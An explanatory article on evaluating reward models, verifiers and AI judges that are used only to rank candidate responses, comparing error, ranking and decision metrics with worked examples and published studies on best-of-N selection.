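# Evaluating reward models and learned scorers used only to rank candidates

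## What does it mean to use a learned scorer only for ranking?

A learned scorer is a trained model that assigns a number to a candidate output, usually a language model's response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, that number is the reward that training tries to increase. In a finished product, it can serve as an estimate of correctness, and the software declines to answer when the estimate is too low. Often, though, a program uses the scorer only to rank candidates. For example, it might generate sixteen responses to one question, score them all, show the user the highest-scoring one, and discard the other fifteen responses and all the scores. The top score could be 0.9 or 43 without changing what the user sees, as long as the right response received it.

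A scorer can select candidates perfectly despite large errors in its predictions, or badly despite small ones. Statisticians usually judge a predictive model by the size of these errors, measured as the distance between its predictions and the truth.

### Reward models, verifiers and AI judges

A reward model scores how good a response is, as judged by the people whose preferences it was trained on. Developers use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they first fit a reward model to human preferences and then train a language model to earn high scores from it. To produce the reward model's training data, annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, Lambert explains that developers usually build a reward model by adding one linear layer on top of an existing language model and reading off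 a single number at the end of the response.

Getting from picks to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, the probability that an annotator picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1. The gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 in 100 annotators should pick A. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible by lowering the average of −log P over all the comparisons. If the annotator picked A, −log P is 0.31 for this pair, and the next update widens the gap a little. If the annotator picked B, it is 1.31, and the update narrows the gap.

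*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields the formula. Each response has a fixed utility. Each annotator perceives that utility with some personal bias and picks whichever response then looks better, and the difference between the annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. The paper also points out that a response in a reward model's training set typically appears in only one comparison. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between the answers of competing chatbots, applies the same formula to whole models, and 130 models there shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. No procedure could estimate a response's score from one comparison alone, so the network has to predict scores from the text, even for responses in the training set.

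A verifier is a scorer meant to estimate whether an answer is correct. Verifiers suit mathematics and code, where developers can label a solution right or wrong without comparing it with another. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) separates outcome verifiers, which score the final answer, from process verifiers, which score each reasoning step. Software then combines the step scores into one score for the solution. Some verifiers, like reward models, have an output layer that produces the score. Others generate text, and *GenSelect* (2025) describes a common way to get a score from them, in which the developer prompts the model for a judgment of whether the solution is correct and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score.

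An AI judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to rate or compare responses. It may give a rating from 0 to 100 or just a yes or no, as the judges in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) do. It may also choose between two responses, in which case the developer has to combine many choices to pick one winner. Comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 comparisons. A knockout tournament takes only 15, but its rounds must run one after another, so the user waits longer.

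### Best-of-N and its relatives

The simplest way to use a scorer only for ranking is best-of-N. A language model generates N responses to the same prompt, independently and with enough randomness that they differ. The scorer gives each response a number, and the program returns the response with the highest one, breaking ties by a fixed rule or at random. If the scores for four responses are 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, which spend extra computation on a single query.

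Best-of-N does not change the language model. Any gain comes from choosing among responses the model could already produce, so the method helps only when the candidates for a prompt differ in quality and the scorer can detect the difference.

Several other procedures use the scores in the same way. In reranking, the scorer reorders candidates that already exist, such as search results or answers from several models. In rejection sampling, developers run best-of-N over a large set of prompts and then fine-tune the language model on the winners. Lambert's lecture suggests 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, since too few make the selection noisy. Developers also use scorers to build training pairs, for example by pairing the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train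 a language model directly on such pairs of better and worse responses.

Filtering a dataset is similar, except that the scorer ranks responses to different prompts against one another. The developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the top fraction of the pool, such as the best 30 percent.

### Changes to the scores that leave the selection alone

We will assume that the four scores above exactly equal the true quality of the four responses. The table shows what happens when someone alters the scores.

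| Scores given to | A | B | C | D | Response kept | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A | 0 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 | A | 17.6 |
| Cubed | 0.343 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.008 | A | 0.09 |
| Lowered by 5 | −4.3 | −4.7 | −4.5 | −4.8 | A | 25 |
| Two scores slightly off | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | C | 0.008 |

Multiplying by ten, cubing and subtracting five are all strictly increasing changes, so they keep the scores in the same order and best-of-N returns the same response. The squared error, however, ranges from almost nothing to 25. Only the last row changes the order at the top, and its error is the smallest of the four altered rows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, criticize squared error as a measure for best-of-N because of this mismatch, since multiplying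 a reward model's scores by a positive constant changes the error but not the response selected. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used just to pick out good responses needs to recover the true reward only up to a monotone transformation, so Bradley-Terry is one of several ways to train it and an ordinary binary classifier can also work.

Only a strictly increasing change to the scores is sure to preserve the ranking. Rounding never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make different scores equal. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the example of four responses with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same rating, the program picks at random and gets 0.74 on average, even though the judge rated no response above a better one.

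Best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 100 from every score for another doesn't change which responses win. Such changes also don't affect which responses are chosen as the best and worst for each prompt.

Bradley-Terry training does not determine this constant. The formula contains only the difference r(A) − r(B), so a constant added to both scores cancels. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same predicted probability, 0.73, and the same loss as scores of 2 and 1, so comparisons within prompts cannot distinguish the two scorers, however many are collected. Rafailov and colleagues define two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and call the resulting ambiguity a well-known under-specification. Training does constrain the size of the gaps between scores, although best-of-N does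 not use that information. Doubling the scores from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88, which the data can show to be too high.

The arbitrary constant causes trouble when scores from different sources are combined. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) considers ensembles, in which several reward models score the same response and the developer takes the median or the minimum. If each model has its own constant for a prompt, the median and minimum are meaningless. The paper's remedy is a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores toward zero.

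Filtering a pooled dataset runs into the same problem with a single scorer. Lambert's textbook gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each, scored from 0.2 to 0.9. Keeping the best response per prompt selects one response for every prompt, while keeping the top five overall selects two for the third prompt and none for the fifth. Adding 1 to all four of the fifth prompt's scores would not change the best response for any prompt, but it would put all four of those responses in the overall top five, leaving one place for the other prompts.

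This happens with real scorers. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to score human-rated responses from HelpSteer. They then adjusted each score by subtracting the model's average score on separately generated responses to the same prompt. The adjustment preserved the order within every prompt but changed between 23 and 50 percent of the 454 responses that each model had selected from the pool. Pooled filtering therefore depends on the order across the whole pool, which a scorer's performance on comparisons within prompts doesn't establish.

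### Score, true quality, reference label and outcome

Suppose a program uses a verifier to pick one of eight proposed fixes for a software bug. The score is the number the verifier gives each fix. True quality is the value the developer wants the choice to maximise, which here is whether the fix removes the bug without breaking anything else. A researcher cannot observe true quality directly, so they use a measurement in its place, called the reference label, such as whether the fix passes a set of tests. The outcome is what happens after the team installs the fix, such as the crash reports stopping or a colleague removing the fix a week later. A fix can pass every test and still fail in use because the tests missed a case.

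Experiments on selection rarely have outcomes to measure, because outcomes arrive late and depend on much besides the chosen output. To find out whether the scorer chose well, the researcher also needs a value for the seven fixes it passed over, which were never installed and so have no outcomes. More time and money would not easily solve this problem. The researcher can, however, apply a reference label to every candidate, chosen or not.

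The labels vary between papers and sometimes within one. Landesberg uses stored scores for responses to Chatbot Arena prompts in the main benchmark, objective correctness on a set of mathematics problems, and another language model's ratings in some smaller trials, and calls each of them the "oracle". Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, with a single annotator per response, and in another test an automatic check of whether the response obeyed its instructions. These labels deserve different amounts of trust. A correctness check on a mathematics answer comes close to true quality. One annotator's rating also reflects that annotator's taste and inconsistency, and when the label is itself a model's rating, the experiment measures how far two models agree. This caveat applies even to a perfect result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that sorting the pool by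 its labels gives the highest achievable label average, but another selection could still have higher true quality.

Sriraman and Block argue that when people only compare responses, it is unclear that any true numerical reward exists beyond the order those comparisons imply. We can observe that readers preferred one poem to another, but not that the first is worth 0.7 and the second 0.5. They therefore measure selection by win rate, the probability that the selected response beats a new one from the original language model, with ties counting half. If they are right, the distance between a score and the true reward is not well defined for much open-ended writing, though agreement about order still is. This problem does not arise for mathematics answers, which are either right or wrong.

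A researcher with the scores and a set of reference labels can measure how far the scores are from the labels, how well the two orderings agree, or how good the scorer's top-ranked responses are according to the labels. In the last row of the table, the first measure looks excellent and the third does not. When a scorer is used only for ranking, should the researcher evaluate it by its errors, its ordering, or the responses it selects?

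## What do the error, ranking and decision metrics measure?

A scorer's errors, its ordering and the responses it selects each have their own metrics, called error, ranking and decision metrics. The differences are easiest to see on one small case. Take a prompt with four responses, W, X, Y and Z, and three scorers:

| Response | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
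| W | 0.9 | 0.68 | 9 | 0.9 |
| X | 0.7 | 0.72 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.7 |

Scorer A is close to the truth on every response except W, which it scores too low, just below X. Scorer B's scores are all ten times too high. Scorer C is exactly right on W and Y but swaps the scores of X and Z. In the formulas below, s is a response's score, q is its true quality and n is the number of candidates.

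### Error metrics

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between score and true quality:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (s − q)²

Scorer A is off by 0.22 on W and by 0.02 on X, which gives an MSE of 0.0122. The MSE is 0.125 for scorer C and 34.4 for scorer B. Scorer A has the lowest MSE, but it is the only one with which best-of-N selects X instead of W, the best response. This can happen because MSE does not depend on which responses the errors fall on, or on whether they move two scores closer together or further apart.

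Verifiers usually output a probability that an answer is correct, and the reference label y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The Brier score is the mean squared error against those labels:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (s − y)²

If a checker marks W and X correct and Y and Z incorrect, scorer A's Brier score is 0.145 and scorer C's is 0.375. Scorer B has no Brier score because it outputs 9, which is not a probability.

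The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, define as one whose expected value is best only when the forecast equals the true probability. The algebra is short. If an answer is correct with probability p and the verifier outputs s, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

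The last term doesn't depend on the verifier's output. For p = 0.7, an output of 0.7 gives 0.21 and an output of 1 gives 0.30.

A verifier's Brier score can improve because the verifier separates correct answers from incorrect ones more sharply, or because its scores move to a more accurate level without changing order. Only sharper separation can change which answer best-of-N returns. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that reads all the candidates for a problem together. It had better Brier scores and up to 6 percent better best-of-64 accuracy, and they concluded that better calibration improves selection. Reading the candidates together may well have improved both, but a Brier score alone cannot show that better calibration caused the better selection.

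Calibration has a metric of its own. A verifier is calibrated if 70 percent of the answers it scores at 0.7 are correct, 40 percent of those at 0.4, and so on. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by score and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ over bins (share of answers in the bin) × |fraction correct in the bin − mean score in the bin|

*Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) used ten bins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adapted the formula to classifiers with many classes by comparing a classifier's confidence in its chosen class with its accuracy. The two-class version, which the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls binary ECE, is enough for verifiers.

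With two bins split at 0.5, scorer A puts W, X and Y in the upper bin. Their mean score is 0.667 and two of the three are correct, so the gap is zero. Z is alone in the lower bin with a gap of 0.2, and the ECE is 0.05. With ten bins the same scores have an ECE of 0.19, so the result depends on the choice of bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, also note that no method can estimate ECE with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data. Pooling answers from different models can hide errors too. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, describe two versions of a model that are right 50 and 70 percent of the time. A constant score of 0.6 has an ECE of zero on the pooled answers and 0.1 on each version separately.

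For selection, the more serious problem is that ECE can be perfect even when the scores contain no information about order. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) point out in *Beyond ECE* that a scorer that gives every answer the average accuracy has an ECE of zero. In the example, this scorer would give all four responses 0.5. Its MSE would be 0.075, which is also better than scorer C's, but the program would be choosing at random.

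An example in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows the conflict more sharply. A wrong answer and a right answer both score 0.5, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. If the wrong answer's score falls to 0.49 and the right one's rises to 0.51, ECE jumps from 0 to 0.49 when each distinct score counts as its own bin. The paper uses this jump to show that ECE is discontinuous. With the same small change, best-of-2 goes from choosing between the two answers at random to always choosing the right one.

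Researchers have to convert a reward model's scores into probabilities before measuring its calibration. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) use the Bradley-Terry formula for this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They group pairs of responses by the gap between their scores, then compare the formula's predictions with how often the higher-scored response was better in each group.

### Ranking metrics

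Pairwise accuracy is the fraction of pairs that the scorer puts in the right order. Four responses form six pairs. Scorer A reverses only W and X, so its accuracy is 5/6. Scorer B gets all six pairs right. Scorer C gets 3/6 because it correctly places W above the other three but reverses every pair among X, Y and Z.

Pairwise accuracy is the main metric for reward models largely because it is easy to measure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that it requires only annotators' preferences, not true values. That paper defines ranking accuracy more broadly, as how often the scorer ranks the best response above K others. With K = 1, this is pairwise accuracy. With K = 3, in the example, it measures whether the scorer ranks W first, which scorer C does and scorer A does not.

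Kendall's tau contains the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. A pair is concordant if scores and true qualities agree on its order and discordant if they disagree:

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so scorer A gets 0.67 and scorer C gets 0.

Spearman's correlation uses d, the difference between a response's rank by score and its rank by true quality:

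rho = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The formula squares d, so a response two places out of position counts four times as much as a response one place out. Scorer A has two responses that are each one place out and gets 0.8, while Scorer C has two that are each two places out and gets 0.2.

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the scores and true qualities divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is not strictly a ranking metric. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it unchanged, so scorer B gets a perfect 1, but cubing them would change it even though their order stays the same. It is also sensitive to outliers. In *Ties Matter*, a study of how to evaluate automatic scorers of machine translation, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added one extreme point to a noisy set of scores and got a Pearson correlation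 of 0.99 but a Kendall's tau of 0.82.

For right-or-wrong labels, the usual ranking metric is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that AUC stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. It also doesn't measure the order among correct answers. With W and X both marked correct, scorer A has a perfect AUC of 1 even though it picks the worse of the two, because AUC doesn't compare W with X.

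*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) rescales the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1 before computing AUC. This matters when AUC is computed across responses to different prompts, because the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores would otherwise affect the comparison. Rescaling does not change AUC within a single prompt.

None of these metrics gives extra weight to the top of the list. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which comes from search-engine evaluation, does:

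DCG = Σ (true quality of the response in position k) / log₂(k + 1)

NDCG is this sum divided by its value for the perfect order. The four positions have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43. Scorer C still scores lower than scorer A, at 0.94 against 0.96, because putting Z second lowers NDCG more than scorer A's swap of W and X. Wen and colleagues use a version that replaces a response's quality with its rank by reference label.

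They also test a newer coefficient, Chatterjee's xi. The calculation lists the responses from worst to best by true quality and adds up the jumps between the scorer's ranks for neighbours on that list:

xi = 1 − 3 Σ |jump| / (n² − 1)

Small jumps mean that the two orders are closely related, but one may be the reverse of the other. With four responses, xi is 0.4 for both the perfect order and its exact reverse, and the reverse would make best-of-N return the worst response. Anyone using xi therefore needs a separate check that higher scores go with higher quality.

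### Decision metrics

Decision metrics need the true quality of the selected response, and most of them also need the qualities of the responses it beat.

- Top-1 accuracy is the fraction of prompts for which the scorer selects the best candidate.
- Best-of-N value is the average true quality of the selected response.
- Regret is the true quality of the best candidate minus that of the selected one.
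- Recovery rate = (selected quality − average quality) / (best quality − average quality), where the averages run over the candidate pool.

Scorer A selects X, so its best-of-4 value is 0.7 and its regret is 0.2. A random choice from the pool would get 0.6 on average, and the best choice would get 0.9. Scorer A therefore gains 0.1 over a random choice out of a possible 0.3, a recovery rate of one third.

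| Metric | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0122 | 34.4 | 0.125 |
| Brier score | 0.145 | none | 0.375 |
| ECE, two bins | 0.05 | none | 0.5 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 5/6 | 6/6 | 3/6 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| AUC | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| NDCG | 0.96 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best-of-4 value | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
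| Regret | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery rate | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

Scorer A beats scorer C on every error and ranking metric but loses to it on every decision metric. A scorer can therefore have smaller errors and order the whole list better, yet still pick a worse top candidate. This single invented prompt shows only that such disagreements are possible. Experiments are needed to find out how often they occur and which metric best predicts selection quality in practice.

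The comparison also depends on N. If the program draws only two of the four responses at random, scorer A's average value is 0.75 and scorer C's is 0.62. Scorer C does barely better than chance because half of the possible pairs leave W out. For this reason Frick and colleagues report a whole curve. They sample 32 responses per prompt, label each as correct or incorrect, and compute the average label of the selected response for every pool size from 1 to 32. From the curve they take both the highest value and the value at 32. The two differ when a larger pool makes the scorer more likely to select a wrong response that it overrates. Scorer A's value drops in this way, from 0.75 with two or three candidates to 0.7 with four.

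Another of their measures, called "error with respect to ground truth", is actually a form of regret. It is the squared difference between the label of the selected response and the best label in the pool. With labels of 0 and 1, it equals 1 when the scorer picks a wrong answer even though the pool contains a right one, and 0 otherwise.

Top-1 accuracy counts all mistakes equally, while regret measures how much quality each one loses. Scorer A loses 0.2 by choosing X, and a scorer that chose Z would lose 0.7, but both have a top-1 accuracy of zero. Top-1 accuracy is more misleading when several candidates are nearly as good as each other. With qualities of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, a random choice misses the best candidate two times in three but loses only 0.01 on average. Hilfiker and colleagues make a similar complaint about finding the source of an epidemic in a network, where accuracy is the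 same whether a wrong guess is one contact away from the source or far across the network.

Regret, though, requires labels whose differences are meaningful. Top-1 accuracy requires only a label for the best candidate, which suits cases where people can compare responses but, as Sriraman and Block argue, a true numerical reward may not exist. Wen and colleagues also use a measure between the two, mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the scorer selects the best response, 1/2 when it selects the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on. It distinguishes X from Z without numerical labels, but it doesn't measure how much better one response is than another.

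Regret is zero when every candidate is equally bad, so it should appear alongside the best-of-N value. The recovery rate doesn't show how much there was to gain, and it depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Landesberg averages the qualities over all prompts and then takes the ratio, while Wen and colleagues compute a ratio for each prompt and average those. Suppose a second prompt offers a possible gain of only 0.01 and scorer A gets all of it. The average of the two ratios is 67 percent, but the ratio of the averages is 35 percent because the second prompt contributes almost nothing to the total. The ratio of the averages is the better guide to what users gain.

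### How the metrics count ties

Suppose scorer A rounds its scores to one decimal place, giving 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. W and X now tie at the top, and the program picks one at random or takes whichever comes first in the list. If the language model generated the responses independently, their order is unrelated to their quality, so taking the first is equivalent to picking at random. The expected quality is the average of the two tied responses, 0.8. Regret falls to 0.1 on average, the recovery rate rises to two thirds and top-1 accuracy becomes one half. Rounding helps here only because scorer A had W and X in the wrong order. A tie between W and X would make scorer B's results worse.

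The rounded scores put five of the six pairs in the right order and tie the sixth, so the ranking metrics depend on how ties are counted. Pairwise accuracy is 5/6 if the tie counts as a mistake, 5.5/6 if it counts as half correct, and 5/5 if it is dropped. Landesberg reports agreement both with ties dropped and with ties counted as half, because dropping ties can make an AI judge that rarely expresses a preference look good. Kendall's tau has even more variants. Deutsch and colleagues found that the Workshop on Machine Translation, which compares translation scorers every year, had changed its formula several times. The rounded scores would get 0.67 under the formula used in 2010, 1 under the 2013 formula, 0.83 under the 2014 formula and 0.91 under the 2021 formula.

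All of these rules penalize a tie equally wherever it occurs. A tie between Y and Z would lower tau as much as one between W and X, even though it would not change which response best-of-N returns.

When a scorer gives every candidate the same score, most versions of tau are undefined because they divide by zero. Researchers usually leave that prompt out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this makes the metric easy to game. When they sorted one scorer's outputs into a few coarse buckets, the hard cases became ties and dropped out of the average, so the scorer's measured correlation rose by a large margin. A recovery rate computed from average qualities keeps such prompts, and the scorer gains nothing on them.

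Reference labels can also tie. In one of the translation datasets, human raters gave equal scores to 53 percent of the pairs. Frick and colleagues exclude tied votes when they compute accuracy on human preferences. When responses tie for the best label, any of them is an equally good selection, so top-1 accuracy should count any of them as a success. If the researcher instead named one of five correct answers "the best" at random, a perfect verifier would score only 20 percent.

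Deutsch and colleagues propose a pairwise accuracy that gives credit when a pair is tied in both the scores and the labels. In their example, six translations have labels of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The metric is 0.93 for the first scorer, which ties the four equal translations, and 0.60 for the second, which gives them different scores. That is sensible when the aim is to describe the quality of every translation. In best-of-6, however, the first scorer selects the translation labelled 1, and the second selects the one labelled 2.

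## Why can a scorer match the labels overall and still pick the wrong answer?

Tests of a scorer usually cover many prompts. A researcher can compute a metric within each prompt and average the results, or pool all the scores and labels and compute the metric once. Pooling is simpler and common, but the result partly reflects comparisons between answers to different prompts, while best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt.

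*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 AI judges on 1,994 answers from six question-answering datasets. It first required each judge's scores to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores across all the answers, and 36 judges passed. It then measured how closely each judge's grades agreed with individual annotators' grades. These are reasonable tests for a judge that will grade answers one at a time, but neither shows whether it can pick the better of two answers to the same question.

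### Agreement about prompts and agreement about answers

Suppose an easy prompt and a hard prompt each have two answers, and two scorers rate all four:

| Prompt | Answer | True quality | Scorer D | Scorer E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Easy | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Scorer D picks the worse answer to both prompts, even though its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with true quality. Scorer E picks the better answer to both, with a correlation of −0.95.

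The reason is that covariance, the top half of Pearson's correlation, is a sum of two parts. When every prompt has the same number of answers,

Cov(s, q) = Cov(prompt's average s, prompt's average q) + average over prompts of Cov(s, q within the prompt)

The between-prompt part measures whether prompts with better answers get higher scores, and the within-prompt part measures whether the better answer to a prompt gets the higher score. For scorer D, the prompt averages are 0.85 and 0.25 in both columns. Each is 0.3 away from the overall average, so the between-prompt part is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Within a prompt, each answer's score and quality are 0.05 away from their averages in opposite directions, so the within-prompt part is −0.0025. The total is 0.0875, and dividing by the variance of 0.0925 gives a correlation of 0.95. Correcting both of scorer D's mistakes would raise it only to 1.

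Ranking metrics have the same problem if they pool candidates from different prompts. Scorer D orders four of the six possible pairs correctly because it gets every pair that mixes the two prompts right.

*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) tests an extreme case, a scorer trained to predict human ratings from the source sentence without seeing the translation. It gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can only learn which sentences tend to get bad translations. The paper compares it with the scorers submitted to the 2023 Workshop on Machine Translation. On Chinese-to-English translations, it tied for fourth, ahead of a scorer built on GPT-4, when the correlation with human ratings was computed over all translations together. When the correlation was computed for each source sentence and then averaged, it tied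 for last and the GPT-4 scorer tied for first.

DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, report a similar result for English-to-German translations from 2024. The source-only scorer had a pooled correlation of 0.26 and ranked 13th of 26, above BLEU, a long-established baseline. Its correlation among translations of the same sentence was zero, so using it for best-of-N would amount to choosing at random.

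Deutsch and colleagues note that the workshop historically grouped translations by source sentence, pooled them in 2021, and reported both versions in 2022. The organisers argued in 2021 that grouping gives only a partial view. Pooling tests whether a scorer can tell good translations from bad ones in absolute terms. Grouping by sentence can't test that ability, but choosing among translations of one sentence doesn't require it.

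### An AI judge on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg measured how much this affects an AI judge's choices, using 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four responses each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote three of the responses, one of them under different instructions, and a larger Llama model wrote the fourth. GPT-5 rated each response separately from 0 to 100, and the highest-rated response won, with ties broken at random.

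| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the labels, all responses pooled | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Recovery rate | 21.0% |
| Top-1 accuracy (chance is 25%) | 31.6% |
| Pairs of responses with tied scores | 67% |

A team that checked only the first row might well have used this judge, even though the judge's choices captured about a fifth of the possible gain over random selection.

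Most of the variation was between prompts, which accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the labels. With those shares, the pooled correlation is

r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The within-prompt correlation is 0.27, so the within-prompt term contributes only 0.06 of the total correlation of 0.47. A judge with the same prompt averages as GPT-5 but no ability to tell better responses from worse ones within a prompt would still have a pooled correlation of about 0.41. Landesberg also argues formally that any pooled correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery rate.

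The within-prompt correlation, r_within, is a closer guide to the recovery rate. If scores and qualities are normally distributed around each prompt's average and never tie, a response whose score is one standard deviation above average has an expected quality r_within standard deviations above average. The top score and the top quality are, on average, the same number of standard deviations above the mean, so the predicted recovery rate equals r_within, which is 27 percent here. The actual rate is lower, which Landesberg attributes to ties and other departures from this model.

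Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 prompts, and the pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all of them. GPT-5.2 did best, with a pooled correlation of 0.87 and a recovery rate of 69.4 percent, and Llama-3.3-70B did worst, with 0.31 and 18.6 percent. The pooled correlation ranked all five judges in the same order as recovery rate, while the within-prompt correlation swapped the second and third. In this small sample, the pooled correlation was a poor guide to how well a judge would select answers, but it would have identified the best judge.

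The reference labels are a weakness of the main test. Landesberg used the stored scores without recomputing them from votes, so it is unclear how closely they follow readers' preferences. A second test avoided this problem by using 512 mathematics problems with checked answers. In that test, the pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and the recovery rate was 30 percent. The two correlations were closer than in the main test because only 30 percent of the variance in correctness was between problems.

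The main test also mixed responses from different models and instructions, whereas best-of-N usually samples from one model. Landesberg ran a pilot with four responses from a single model and got a pooled correlation of 0.70 but a recovery rate of 2.2 percent. The pilot had only 24 prompts, and its labels were another model's ratings, so the exact figures are unreliable.

### Ties and direct comparison

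GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible ratings. For 99 percent of prompts, at least two responses tied for the top rating, so the program usually chose among them at random.

GPT-5's ratings probably tie often because it gives most of the responses to a prompt the same few ratings. Having only 20 levels does not explain the ties. If ratings were spread randomly and evenly over 20 levels, about 5 percent of pairs would tie. When Landesberg rounded continuous scores to 20 levels in a simulation, the recovery rate fell only from 57.6 to 54.9 percent.

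*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found lower but still substantial tie rates in models that rate how relevant a passage is to a search query. The models gave both passages the same rating in about 24 to 45 percent of comparisons, and ties were more common when the passages were closer in relevance. When the ratings differed, even the weakest model put the better passage first more than 85 percent of the time.

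*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) found ties in 26.7 percent of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Averaging 16 ratings per solution reduced this to 5.5 percent. Averaging all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, eliminated ties. For example, if a model has a 60 percent chance of writing 4 and a 40 percent chance of writing 5, the score is 4.4 instead of 4.

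Another remedy is to show the judge two responses together and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs that it had also rated separately. Direct comparison cut the tie rate from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and raised the recovery rate from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. In 3,662 pairs, the separate ratings had tied although the labels differed. When GPT-5 compared these responses directly, it almost always chose one, and it was right 78.5 percent of the time.

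The improvement from direct comparison may not carry over to larger pools. Choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which made the choice almost trivial. The labels were again the stored scores. When Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four responses instead of rating each response separately, recovery fell from 26.2 to 12.3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8 to 68.6 percent for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used about twice as many tokens. In another best-of-4 test, on 3,741 prompts, recovery rose from 20.7 to 51.3 percent, but almost every prompt lacked some of the comparisons. Landesberg's results therefore don't settle whether direct comparison helps with more than two candidates.

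The evidence from code and mathematics is more favourable. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own solutions from 1 to 10, either separately or in pairs. Rating in pairs improved the accuracy of the selected solution by up to 10 percent. Their method mostly matches solutions with similar records so far, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, rather than comparing every pair. It also gives more weight to wins by a wide margin.

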